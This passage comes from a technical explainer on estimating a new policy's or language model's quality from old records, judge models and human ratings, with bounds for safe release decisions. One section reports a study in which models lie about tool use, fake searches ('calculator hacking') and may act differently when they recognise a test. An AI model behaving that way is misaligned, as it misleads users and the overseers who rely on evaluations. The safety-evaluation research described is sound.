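The bias is the judge's average error on new replies minus its average error on old ones, so a judge that overrates every reply by the same amount causes no bias. In the example, the judge overrates new replies by $0.6 \times 0.15 = 0.09$ on average and old ones by 0.015. PPI removes the 0.015 and gives 0.875, so the company would still expect the model to meet its threshold.

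### Five models and 4,961 prompts

Landesberg and Narayan compared the estimators on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The old policy was Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The new policies were the same model with another random seed, the same model with different standing instructions, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and a version that deliberately gave poor and confusing answers.

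GPT-5 supplied the reference ratings in place of people. The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, cost about a sixteenth as much. The researchers fitted a curve that predicts the reference rating from the judge's score, using reference ratings for 5% to 100% of the sample. The table shows how often each estimator put a pair of models in the right order, averaged over 1,250 runs. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is on a scale from 0 to 1 and excludes the deliberately poor model.

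| Estimator | Pairs in the right order | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method, raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Direct method, calibrated for score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| DR, same calibration, smoothed weights | 94.1% | 0.026 |
| DR, calibrated for score, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Importance sampling (IS), smoothed weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Self-normalized IS | 38.3% | 0.160 |

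Landesberg and Narayan had expected smoothing the weights to make IS work. They made the weights depend on the judge's score, which raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the records to between 82% and 95% for the three models that differed from the old one. Yet the rankings remained no better than chance, which would get 50% of the pairs right. Weights this even are all close to 1, so the estimate probably stayed near the old model's own average. That would also explain the low RMSE, if the remaining models were about equally good.

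The raw weights were also inaccurate. For the copy of the old model with a new seed, every weight should have been 1, which would make the effective sample size equal to the number of records. It was only 26% of that number. The researchers attribute this to inconsistencies in how the hosting service computes a text's probability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer such probabilities for their chat models.

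The near tie between DR and the direct method is weak evidence about whether weighted ratings can fix a biased judge. In this version of DR, the correction is based on the difference between two fits of the calibration curve, one to all the reference ratings and one that leaves some out. It doesn't compare the curve directly with the ratings, so it can detect little bias.

### A limit on what old replies can show

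To explain the failure of IS, Landesberg and Narayan derive a lower bound on its standard error. Let $\mathcal T$ be the replies that are typical of the new model, defined so that it writes a share $\alpha = 0.9$ of its replies there. Let $\beta$ be the share of the old model's replies that fall in $\mathcal T$. Then

$$\text{standard error} \ \ge\ \frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

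where $\sigma$ is the smallest standard deviation of the rating for any reply in $\mathcal T$. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two models spread their probability within $\mathcal T$, and it is zero if they spread it the same way. The first factor reflects that about $\beta n$ old replies have to stand in for 90% of the new model's behavior.

For the larger Llama, $\beta$ was 0.19, so $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$ is about 2.1. The researchers report that poor coverage inflated the standard error about 24-fold, so most of the inflation must come from $\chi^2$. Old replies of the right general kind aren't enough if the two models give very different probabilities to the exact texts. The unreliable probabilities also affect this estimate, and the researchers can't fully separate the two problems.

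The proof uses the exact weights. Smoothed weights can have a variance below the bound, but the estimate may then no longer describe the new model.

A simulation with exact probabilities showed that coverage collapses even without software errors. When the models differed moderately or greatly, $\beta$ fell from above 0.8 for replies of 25 tokens to below 0.01 for replies of 400. The RMSE of IS grew 20- to 50-fold, while that of the direct method stayed at about 0.01. Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on old replies only if $\beta$ is at least 0.7, a threshold that only the copy of the old model met in their test.

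### Rating the new model's own replies

The company can also have people rate some of the new model's replies. The rated and unrated replies then come from the same model, so every correct weight is one and PPI is unbiased.

Landesberg and Narayan use such ratings to audit the judge. For each new model, they suggest rating 50 to 200 replies and testing whether the calibrated judge's average error is zero. If it isn't, they advise refitting the calibration curve or not reporting an absolute value. Three of their four new models passed. The judge overrated the fourth, a deliberately poor model, by 0.31, but this did not change its place in the ranking. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o mini overrated its own code by 0.065.

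Passing the test with few ratings is weak evidence that the judge is accurate. In the chatbot example, where the judge overrates new replies by 0.09, a test at the usual 5% level would miss the error about 63% of the time with 50 ratings and 9% of the time with 200. The average error can also be zero when the judge overrates replies for some groups of users and underrates them for others. It is safer to subtract the measured error from the estimate whether or not that error is statistically significant. Landesberg and Narayan do this for their confidence intervals, and they refit the calibration curve in every bootstrap sample. The resulting intervals contained the reference value about 95% of the time, while intervals from raw judge scores contained it in none of 50 repetitions.

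How much a judge adds to the human ratings depends on how well it predicts them. For $m$ rated and $N$ unrated replies from the new model, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* amounts to

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat q)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(r-\hat q)}{m}.$$

Suppose people would accept 80% of replies, and the company has 200 human ratings and 10,000 yes-or-no verdicts from a judge. If the judge passes 95% of acceptable replies but also 40% of unacceptable ones, the estimate is as precise as one from 264 human ratings alone. If the judge passes 98% of acceptable replies and only 10% of unacceptable ones, the estimate is as precise as one from about 820 human ratings.

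### Weights learned from features of the text

Sometimes the right people aren't available to rate the new replies. A company might have ratings from paid online workers but want to know how older patients would judge a health chatbot. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, build a DR estimator for such cases. One input to their reward model is a score from a language model told to answer as a person of a given age, background and so on. Their weights correct for differences in the raters and the conversations, and for raters who drop out.

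The weights compare a short summary of each conversation, 15 numbers long, along with the rater's characteristics. This avoids the product over tokens. The researchers also avoid estimating probabilities, by choosing the weight function $\hat\rho$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{rated}}[\hat\rho^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\hat\rho],$$

leaving aside the part that handles missing ratings. Averaging $\hat\rho$ over the target population is the same as averaging $\rho\hat\rho$ over the rated one, where $\rho$ is the true weight. The expression therefore equals $\mathbb{E}_{\text{rated}}[(\hat\rho-\rho)^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{rated}}[\rho^2]$. The last term doesn't depend on $\hat\rho$, so the minimum is at the true weight, and the analyst needs only a sample from each population.

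Guerdan and colleagues tested this on two sets of real conversations, DICES and PRISM, while varying the dropout rate, the quality of the simulated raters and how much the rated sample differed from the target. DICES has human ratings of harmfulness from 1 to 4. PRISM uses a helpfulness scale from 1 to 100, and GPT-5 stood in for its human raters. The table shows the average absolute error and how often a 95% interval contained the true value. PPI++ and RePPI are refinements of PPI.

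| Method | Error, DICES | Coverage, DICES | Error, PRISM | Coverage, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated raters alone | 0.34 | 0% | 10.00 | 0% |
| PPI++ | 0.06 | 1% | 1.03 | 0% |
| RePPI | 0.04 | 40% | 0.63 | 66% |
| DR, weights from separate models | 0.05 | 32% | 0.68 | 82% |
| DR, weights learned directly | 0.02 | 86% | 0.46 | 93% |

With weights from separate models, the DR formula did no better than RePPI on DICES. The method assumes that average ratings are the same in both populations when the conversations and raters have the same recorded features. Anything that affects ratings but is missing from those features creates the same problem as a cause missing from the hospital's charts.

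### Matching replies by meaning

Xiang and colleagues apply a similar idea to a change of model. They use an embedding, which turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together. They then choose weights $w_i$ for the rated old replies that make the weighted set as close as possible to the new replies. Closeness here is the total distance needed to move one set onto the other, a problem known as optimal transport. The estimate is

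$$\hat V_{\text{OTROPE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat q(x_j,\tilde a_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

Nothing else constrains the weights, so the exact solution assigns each new reply's share of $1/N$ to the nearest rated old reply. This in effect uses the judge's error on the old reply as an estimate of its error on the new one. In practice, Xiang and colleagues smooth the solution, which spreads each share over several neighbors.

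In the chatbot example, if the embedding separates long replies from short ones, long replies get 60% of the weight. The correction is $-0.09$ and the estimate is 0.80. If the embedding contains no information about length, the correction is about $-0.015$ and the estimate is 0.875, the same as with PPI.

The estimate converges to the true value if there are rated old replies in every region of the embedding that new replies reach, and if the judge's error depends only on a text's position in the embedding and changes smoothly with it. It also converges if the judge's error shrinks to zero for every possible reply, no matter how poor the matching is. Xiang and colleagues call the estimator doubly robust because either set of conditions is enough.

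Convergence can be slow. If there are enough old replies near each new one, the part of the error that depends on the number of ratings $n$ shrinks like $n^{-1/d_0}$, where $d_0$ is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embedded texts vary. With $d_0 = 10$, halving that part of the error would take about a thousand times as many ratings.

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two collections of human preferences, RewardBench 2 and Chatbot Arena. They defined a model's value as the share of comparisons it would win against a pool of opponents. The judge was a weighted combination of small language models, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table shows the average absolute error over ten repetitions.

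| Estimator | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human replies | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS | 0.263 | 0.273 | 0.414 | 0.272 |
| DR | 0.129 | 0.125 | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| PPI | 0.105 | 0.139 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| OTROPE | 0.071 | 0.103 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| One large judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.164 | 0.159 | 0.153 | 0.228 |

OTROPE had the lowest error in every column. Its lead on the first two targets is uncertain because its results varied a lot between repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.046 and 0.077. Both halves of the estimator mattered, since the error for the mixed target in the first column was 0.256 with the judges alone and 0.258 with the matched ratings alone.

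The researchers then replaced the embedding with counts of words and word pairs. With a majority vote of the judges and GPT-4 as the target, the error was 0.105 for DR and 0.114 for OTROPE. With the weighted combination of judges, the errors for GPT-4 fell to 0.023 for DR, 0.028 for PPI and 0.013 for OTROPE. PPI uses no importance weights, so its improvement must come from combining the judges better rather than from better matching.

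Xiang and colleagues did not have access to the models' probabilities, so they trained a classifier to tell old replies from new ones and derived the weights from its predictions. These results therefore don't show how DR would perform with exact weights.

### Replaying 1.3 million conversations

OpenAI uses old conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. A GPT-5 grader then checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as harassment or lying about the use of tools. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. This amounts to the direct method, with the grader as the reward model and no weighted correction.

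The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. After each release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the results with the forecast. This tests whether the simulated replies resemble real ones, but not whether the grader is right. If the grader missed half of all harassment both before and after release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate was twice as high.

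The baseline was a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the baseline in 7 (54%). Across three releases and all 20 categories, forecasts and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, probably in part because some categories are always far more common than others.

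Replaying real conversations also made tests harder for the model to distinguish from real use. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. If a model behaves differently during tests, the tests in effect evaluate a different policy from the one users will get.

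For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They improved the simulation after the model's release but fixed the final forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Their main hypothesis was that the forecasts would beat the assumption that nothing changes from the previous model. The data did not support it ($p = 0.66$). The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across categories was slightly worse. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

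| Misbehavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools correctly showed a threefold increase, which assuming no change would have missed. The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The rate was forecast to fall but rose, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been off by a factor of 3.

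To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any remaining gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the gap came from a difference between their software for generating replies and the software that serves users, and they have since fixed that difference. Tools that depend on outside systems remain hard to imitate, especially for agents that act over many steps.

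### What human ratings could correct

Human ratings of the simulated replies could correct the grader. A plain random sample would be wasteful for rare misbehavior, since 1,000 replies would contain on average 0.35 cases of something that happens 35 times in 100,000. The company could instead choose replies for rating with a probability $e_j$ that depends on the grader's output. Landesberg and Narayan give the general formula, where $L_j$ is 1 if people rated reply $j$ and 0 otherwise:

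$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[\hat q_j + \frac{L_j}{e_j}\,\big(r_j-\hat q_j\big)\Big].$$

This is a DR estimator whose propensities the company sets itself, so they are exactly right and nothing unrecorded can affect who gets rated.

Checking replies by hand corrects the grader's false alarms better than its missed cases. Suppose the grader flags 40 of 100,000 simulated replies, and people check all 40 plus a random 2,000 of the rest. They will find every false alarm. But if the grader missed 20 real cases, the sample has about a two-thirds chance of containing none of them, and each one it does contain will count as about 50 in the estimate.

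Such ratings would not have corrected the forecast for calculator hacking, because the simulated replies contained too little of the behavior and careful raters would have confirmed that. Correcting the forecast would require replies from the real environment, and before the new model's release only older models have produced any. The company could replay an older model's conversations, compare the simulated rate with the real one, and adjust the new forecast by the difference. Like PPI, this adjustment assumes the error is the same for both models.

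A simulation can easily miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which failures are likely, then reweighting the results. The company would again know the weights exactly. But reweighting old conversations can't reveal a failure that depends on a new ability none of them call on.

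## From an estimate to a release decision

Suppose the hospital's analyst gets a doubly robust (DR) estimate of 0.86 for a new policy, just above the required safe rate of 0.85. With 1,000 records and the reward model that ignores the dose, the standard error is about 0.03. A policy that is safe for only 83% of patients would get an estimate of 0.86 or higher from about one in six such sets of records.

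A stricter rule is to deploy only if the lower confidence bound on the safe rate exceeds the threshold:

$$\hat V - z_{1-\delta}\,\widehat{\text{SE}} > 0.85.$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance of error that the hospital accepts, and $z_{1-\delta}$ is 1.645 when $\delta = 0.05$. In the worked example the margin is 0.05, so the estimate must exceed about 0.90. The unsafe policy would pass in about one in a thousand sets of records, compared with one in twenty if the hospital looked only at the estimate. The milder policy, which gives the bold dose 20% of the time and has a true value of 0.90, would still pass about 99% of the time because its weights are smaller.

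Among policies that are better than the threshold, the rule is most likely to reject those that are only slightly better. Shrinking the margin to 0.03 takes about 2,800 records with DR and the model that ignores the dose, or 6,160 with plain importance sampling (IS). Even then, a policy with a true safe rate of 0.88 would pass only about half the time, and raising that to 80% would take about 2.3 times as many records. A policy that fails may therefore be safe, even though the hospital can't show that from its records.

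### What each bound assumes

The formula above assumes that the average of the estimator's terms is roughly normal. Concentration inequalities don't need this assumption. They hold for any number of independent records, as long as the analyst knows the range $b$ between the smallest and largest possible term. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, and the empirical Bernstein inequality also uses the sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$. Their margins are

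$$b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

In the example $b$ is 6 for both IS and DR. The bootstrap figures below are approximations for a version that corrects for skewness.

| 95% lower bound | Margin with 1,000 records, IS | Same, DR | Records for a margin of 0.03, IS | Same, DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
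| Normal approximation | 0.074 | 0.050 | 6,160 | 2,800 |
| Bootstrap | 0.070 | 0.056 | 5,800 | 3,200 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.175 | 0.135 | 20,100 | 10,800 |
| Hoeffding | 0.232 | 0.232 | 59,900 | 59,900 |

DR does not tighten confidence intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, because their width does not depend on the variance. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that in practice people use normal approximations.

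However, the normal approximation errs in opposite directions for the two estimators. A few large positive terms dominate the plain IS estimate of the safe rate, which makes its lower bound slightly too cautious. DR's lower bound is too high too often. Each patient harmed by the bold dose contributes $-4.6$ to the DR average, so a set of records that happens to contain few such patients gives both a high estimate and a small standard error. With 1,000 records, DR's nominal 95% lower bound is above the true value about 7% of the time instead of 5%. The bootstrap margin for DR is wider because it corrects for this.

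### High-confidence off-policy evaluation

With many decisions per record, the range can be enormous. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated 100,000 trajectories of a simplified Mountain Car task, with 20 steps each. The largest possible weighted return was about $10^{9.4}$, but the largest one they observed was about 316. The average was 0.191, and the 95% lower bounds were:

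| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson, which uses the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Their new bound | 0.154 |

Their bound caps each weighted return at some value $c$ and applies the empirical Bernstein inequality to the capped values, with $c$ in place of $b$. Capping cannot raise the average of nonnegative returns, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. They choose $c$ using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound from the rest.

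Thomas and colleagues also tried the method on a simulator trained on data from a large company's website, where the new advertising policy earned 0.086 clicks per visitor and the old one 0.0765. The method needed 2 million trajectories to show an improvement with 95% confidence. The lower bound was then 0.077, which they thought might not justify the cost of switching. With 5 million trajectories, the bound was 0.0803.

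A companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), compared this bound with a t-test and a bootstrap on skewed data resembling weighted returns. In 100,000 trials, the concentration bound was never wrong. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5% throughout. Thomas and colleagues call methods that rely on a false but reasonable assumption "semi-safe". In a program that repeatedly improved its policy, the bootstrap could justify a change after as few as 50 trajectories. Hanna and colleagues likewise report that bootstrapping can reduce the data needed by a factor of ten.

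None of these bounds covers hidden confounding, and all of them assume that future patients resemble past ones.

### Seldonian tests

In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to machine learning in general. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a fictional character, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\big(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

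$D$ is the data, $\text{alg}(D)$ is the model or policy the algorithm returns, and $g$ is a user-chosen measure of bad behavior. For the hospital, $g$ could be 0.85 minus the policy's safe rate. The algorithm uses part of the data to choose a candidate and the rest to test it. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place. An algorithm that relies on the normal approximation is only "quasi-Seldonian".

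In one test, a Seldonian program adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Across 200 trials, it never switched to a policy that made low blood sugar more common. An ordinary program often did, although its objective penalized low blood sugar. A longer technical version of the study, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), reports that the quasi-Seldonian program began returning new policies frequently after 100 to 150 days of data. Without one of its variance-reduction steps, the program sometimes returned a harmful policy, but well under 5% of the time.

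The guarantee limits how often the procedure releases an unsafe policy, not the chance that a released policy is unsafe. Suppose an organization tests 100 policies. Two are safe, and each has an 80% chance of passing. The other 98 are just below the safety threshold, and each has a 5% chance of passing. On average, the organization will release 1.6 safe policies and 4.9 unsafe ones.

Later work applied the same test in new settings. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021) used DR with a t-test as one way to check policies against safety constraints. In simulations, its programs consistently satisfied the constraints, while simpler baselines often didn't. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues applied the test to three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025). Each trained model answers held-out prompts,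 and a learned cost model scores the answers for harm. The method returns the trained model only if the upper bound on its average cost is at most zero. The test needs no importance weights because the scored answers come from the trained model itself.

That test is only as reliable as the cost model, and a language-model judge has the same problem. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model on people's judgments of which of two answers is more harmful. These comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a score of zero need not correspond to any particular rate of harm.

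*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the policy it returns but can't regulate one that someone else has already trained.

### Which way clipping errs

Capping is cautious in these bounds because the returns measure something good. If the analyst scores harm instead, capping the weights makes the policy look safer than it is. With a cap of 3 in the worked example, the estimated safe rate averages $0.38 + 0.07 \times 3 = 0.59$, while the estimated harm rate averages $0.02 + 0.03 \times 3 = 0.11$, which implies a safe rate of 0.89. The true safe rate is 0.80, so scoring harm would lead the hospital to approve the unsafe policy.

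*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, clipping lowers the expected estimate by at most 1 minus the average clipped weight. That average is 0.7 here, so the harm rate lies between 0.11 and 0.41 and the safe rate between 0.59 and 0.89. Scoring harmful outcomes as 1 gives the low end of the harm range, and scoring safe outcomes as 1 gives the high end.

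Adding a constant to every propensity biases the estimate in the same direction. Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini (2023), in *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right*, call this bias pessimistic because their rewards are nonnegative, but it would be optimistic for harms. An analyst who wants an upper bound on harm can subtract a lower bound on the safe rate from 1, which Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) call "mirroring" in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*. *PERRY* clips weights at a level proportional to the square root of the number of records. This keeps the estimate consistent, but the guarantee doesn't account for the bias in a finite sample.

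DR's terms can be very negative, and capping them from above doesn't change that. Waudby-Smith and colleagues instead keep the weights unchanged and replace each reward prediction $\hat q(x,a)$ with the smaller of $\hat q(x,a)$ and $k/\rho(x,a)$ in both parts of the DR formula, so no term can fall below $-k$. The estimate stays unbiased when the propensities are known. With $k=1$ in the worked example, the lowest term rises from $-4.6$ to $-0.5$, but the variance per record rises from 0.93 to 1.68.

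### Harm that leaves no trace

Suppose the logging policy took some action once in 1,000 decisions, the action harms 5% of patients, and the target policy always takes it. In 10,000 records the action appears about ten times. The chance that none of those records shows harm is

$$(1 - 0.001 \times 0.05)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.61.$$

In about 61% of such data sets, plain IS gives a harm rate of zero with a standard error of zero. A single recorded harm would have a weight of 1,000 and raise the estimate to 0.10, twice the true rate. The bootstrap doesn't help, because resampling records without harm can't produce any. DR has the same problem if its reward model, fitted to these records, predicts that the action never causes harm, since every prediction error is then zero.

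If the action appears exactly ten times without harm, the 95% upper bound on its harm rate depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| IS on harm, normal approximation or bootstrap | 0 |
| Exact binomial bound from the ten patients | 0.26 |
| IS on safety, normal approximation | 0.52 |
| IS on harm, empirical Bernstein | 0.86 |

The binomial bound assumes that the ten patients resemble those who would get the action under the new policy. Using it to rule out a harm rate above 5% would require 59 unharmed patients, which means about 59,000 records.

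An action may also be rarest among the patients at greatest risk. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to one patient in five but to only one in 1,000 in a small high-risk group. The overall effective sample size could be large even though the records include almost no high-risk patients who received the new treatment. The analyst should therefore count the records of each action separately for each kind of patient who could plausibly suffer serious harm.

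### Choosing the best of many candidates

If the hospital drafts 20 policies and tests the one with the highest estimate, it will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high. Suppose all 20 have a true safe rate of 0.80 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest estimate will average about 0.856, above the threshold. Estimates from the same records usually have correlated errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

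Lower bounds have this problem too. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* notes that testing two policies at level $\delta$ can raise the chance of approving an unsafe one to $2\delta$. One remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates and 1,000 records, this increases the DR margin from 0.050 to 0.086. For 1,000 candidates it would be 0.119, although the normal approximation is less reliable at such an extreme confidence level. Gabbianelli and colleagues prove a guarantee for choosing from a set of policies, and its error also grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies.

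Thomas and colleagues instead use a fifth of the data to find one candidate and test it on the rest. The test is valid only if nobody uses its records to revise the candidate. In the hospital's example, the margin would be about 0.056, but a search on 200 records may miss the best policy. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020) choose the policy with the highest lower bound rather than the highest estimate, which favors policies that the records cover well.

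Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, use DR to compare a fixed list of policies before a live experiment. In simulations with 3,000 records, several policies that used the context had similarly high estimates, while policies that ignored it were clearly worse when the best treatment depended on the context. They treat the estimates as a way to screen candidates rather than a guarantee of their exact ranking, partly because the policies would keep learning after release, while the estimates assume that each one stays fixed.

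### Records from a policy that was still learning

The logging policy may also have been learning while it made the records. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Adaptive Weighting with Data from Contextual Bandits* (Zhan, Hadad and colleagues, 2021) shows why reward models fitted to such records tend to be biased downward. A treatment that does badly by chance at first gets fewer later trials, so the early bad luck tends to stay in its average, whereas a treatment that does well by chance gets more trials, which correct the error. The direct method inherits the reward model's bias.

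DR stays unbiased if the software recorded its exact action probabilities and each prediction uses only earlier records. But DR's weights grow as the software stops choosing actions that the target policy would take. In a simulation with 1,000 records per run, the direct method had a substantial downward bias, while DR had high variance and heavy tails, even though overlap between the two policies had worsened only in contexts that made up 40% of cases.

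Zhan and colleagues give noisier records less weight. Let $v_t$ be the average of $\sum_a \pi_e(a \mid x)^2/\pi_{b,t}(a \mid x)$ over contexts, where $\pi_{b,t}$ is the logging policy at time $t$. They weight each DR term by $1/v_t$ to minimize the variance or by $1/\sqrt{v_t}$ to stabilize it. For example, if the hospital's software gave the bold dose 10% of the time for the first 500 patients and 1% for the next 500, $v_t$ would rise from 3.8 to 36. If the variance of each term is proportional to $v_t$, the first weighting would cut the variance of the estimate by about 66% and the second by about 57%, compared with equal weights.

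The advantage of choosing $1/\sqrt{v_t}$ is that an ordinary normal interval can be valid in large samples. This requires that the software not stop exploring too quickly and that its long-run behavior be stable, so that early luck doesn't decide which treatment it settles on. Zhan and colleagues also let the weights depend on the context, which controls the variance better but requires stronger assumptions for valid intervals.

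Checking the results repeatedly also raises the risk of releasing an unsafe policy. If the hospital recomputes an ordinary 95% bound every week and releases the policy the first time it passes, an unsafe policy gets a new chance to pass each week. Waudby-Smith and colleagues solve this with confidence sequences. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true value, however long the analyst keeps checking. Their DR version allows the logging policy to change as it learns and doesn't require a known maximum weight. The logging policy must choose actions with some randomness, so the method can't use records from software that always picks the action with the highest score. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) found that an earlier version gave intervals not much wider than approximate intervals designed for a single check.

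### Looking past the average

Two policies with the same average can differ greatly in their worst outcomes. Suppose 5% of patients reach a potassium level of 7 mmol/L, which scores 0.73 on the *APRIL* scale, and everyone else stays in the normal range. The average reward would be 0.987, but the average over the worst 5% of patients would be 0.73. The second average is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at the 5% level.

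Huang, Leqi and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, estimate such quantities by first estimating the whole distribution of rewards under the target policy. The IS version gives the share of rewards at or below any level $t$:

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i\,\mathbf{1}\{r_i \le t\}.$$

The DR version adds a model that predicts this share for each context and action. The analyst can compute the average, the variance and CVaR from one estimated distribution, with error bounds that hold for all three at once.

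Tail estimates need more data than estimates of the overall average. For rewards between 0 and 1, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the distribution can cause an error of up to $\varepsilon/\alpha$ in the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes, so the bound for the worst 5% is 20 times as wide. Huang and colleagues don't cover value-at-risk, the cutoff for the worst outcomes rather than their average. A small error in the distribution can move that cutoff a long way.

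Measuring tail risk adds no information when rewards are only 0 or 1, because the average determines the whole distribution. The hospital would have to record severity for tail risk to be informative. It may also want to know the range of outcomes for one new patient, which is wider than the interval for the average. Wan, Li and Wu (2025) construct intervals for individual outcomes in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*.

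### The order of the checks

A reviewer at the hospital could work in this order, stopping as soon as a check fails:

1. Before anyone computes an estimate, fix the outcome, the threshold, the confidence level and the list of candidates. Set aside test records that nobody uses to design or choose a policy.
2. Check that the recorded doses are the ones patients got, and that future patients will resemble those in the records.
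3. Count the records for each action in each important group of patients. Stop if the new policy relies on actions with no records, or with too few to rule out an unacceptable rate of serious harm. No overall estimate can make up for this.
4. Find out how the old policy chose its actions. If the propensities are estimates, check them and see how much the result changes under other plausible models. Ask the doctors what they considered but didn't record. Stop if a hidden factor of plausible strength could push the safe rate below the threshold.
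5. Compute DR with cross-fitting and compare it with the direct method and IS. If the policy passes only because of the reward model's predictions for rarely used actions, treat the result as a prediction that still needs testing.
6. Compute the lower bound on the test records, scoring safety as 1 if there is any clipping. Stop if it is below the threshold, however high the estimate is.
7. Repeat the check for severe outcomes and for the groups at greatest risk. A good average shouldn't override a bad result here.

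If the hospital stops, it keeps the old policy while it collects better evidence or drafts a milder version of the new one. A policy that passes every check can start with a small group of patients under close monitoring. The hospital can analyze their outcomes without importance weights, and a confidence sequence lets it look at the results as often as it likes.
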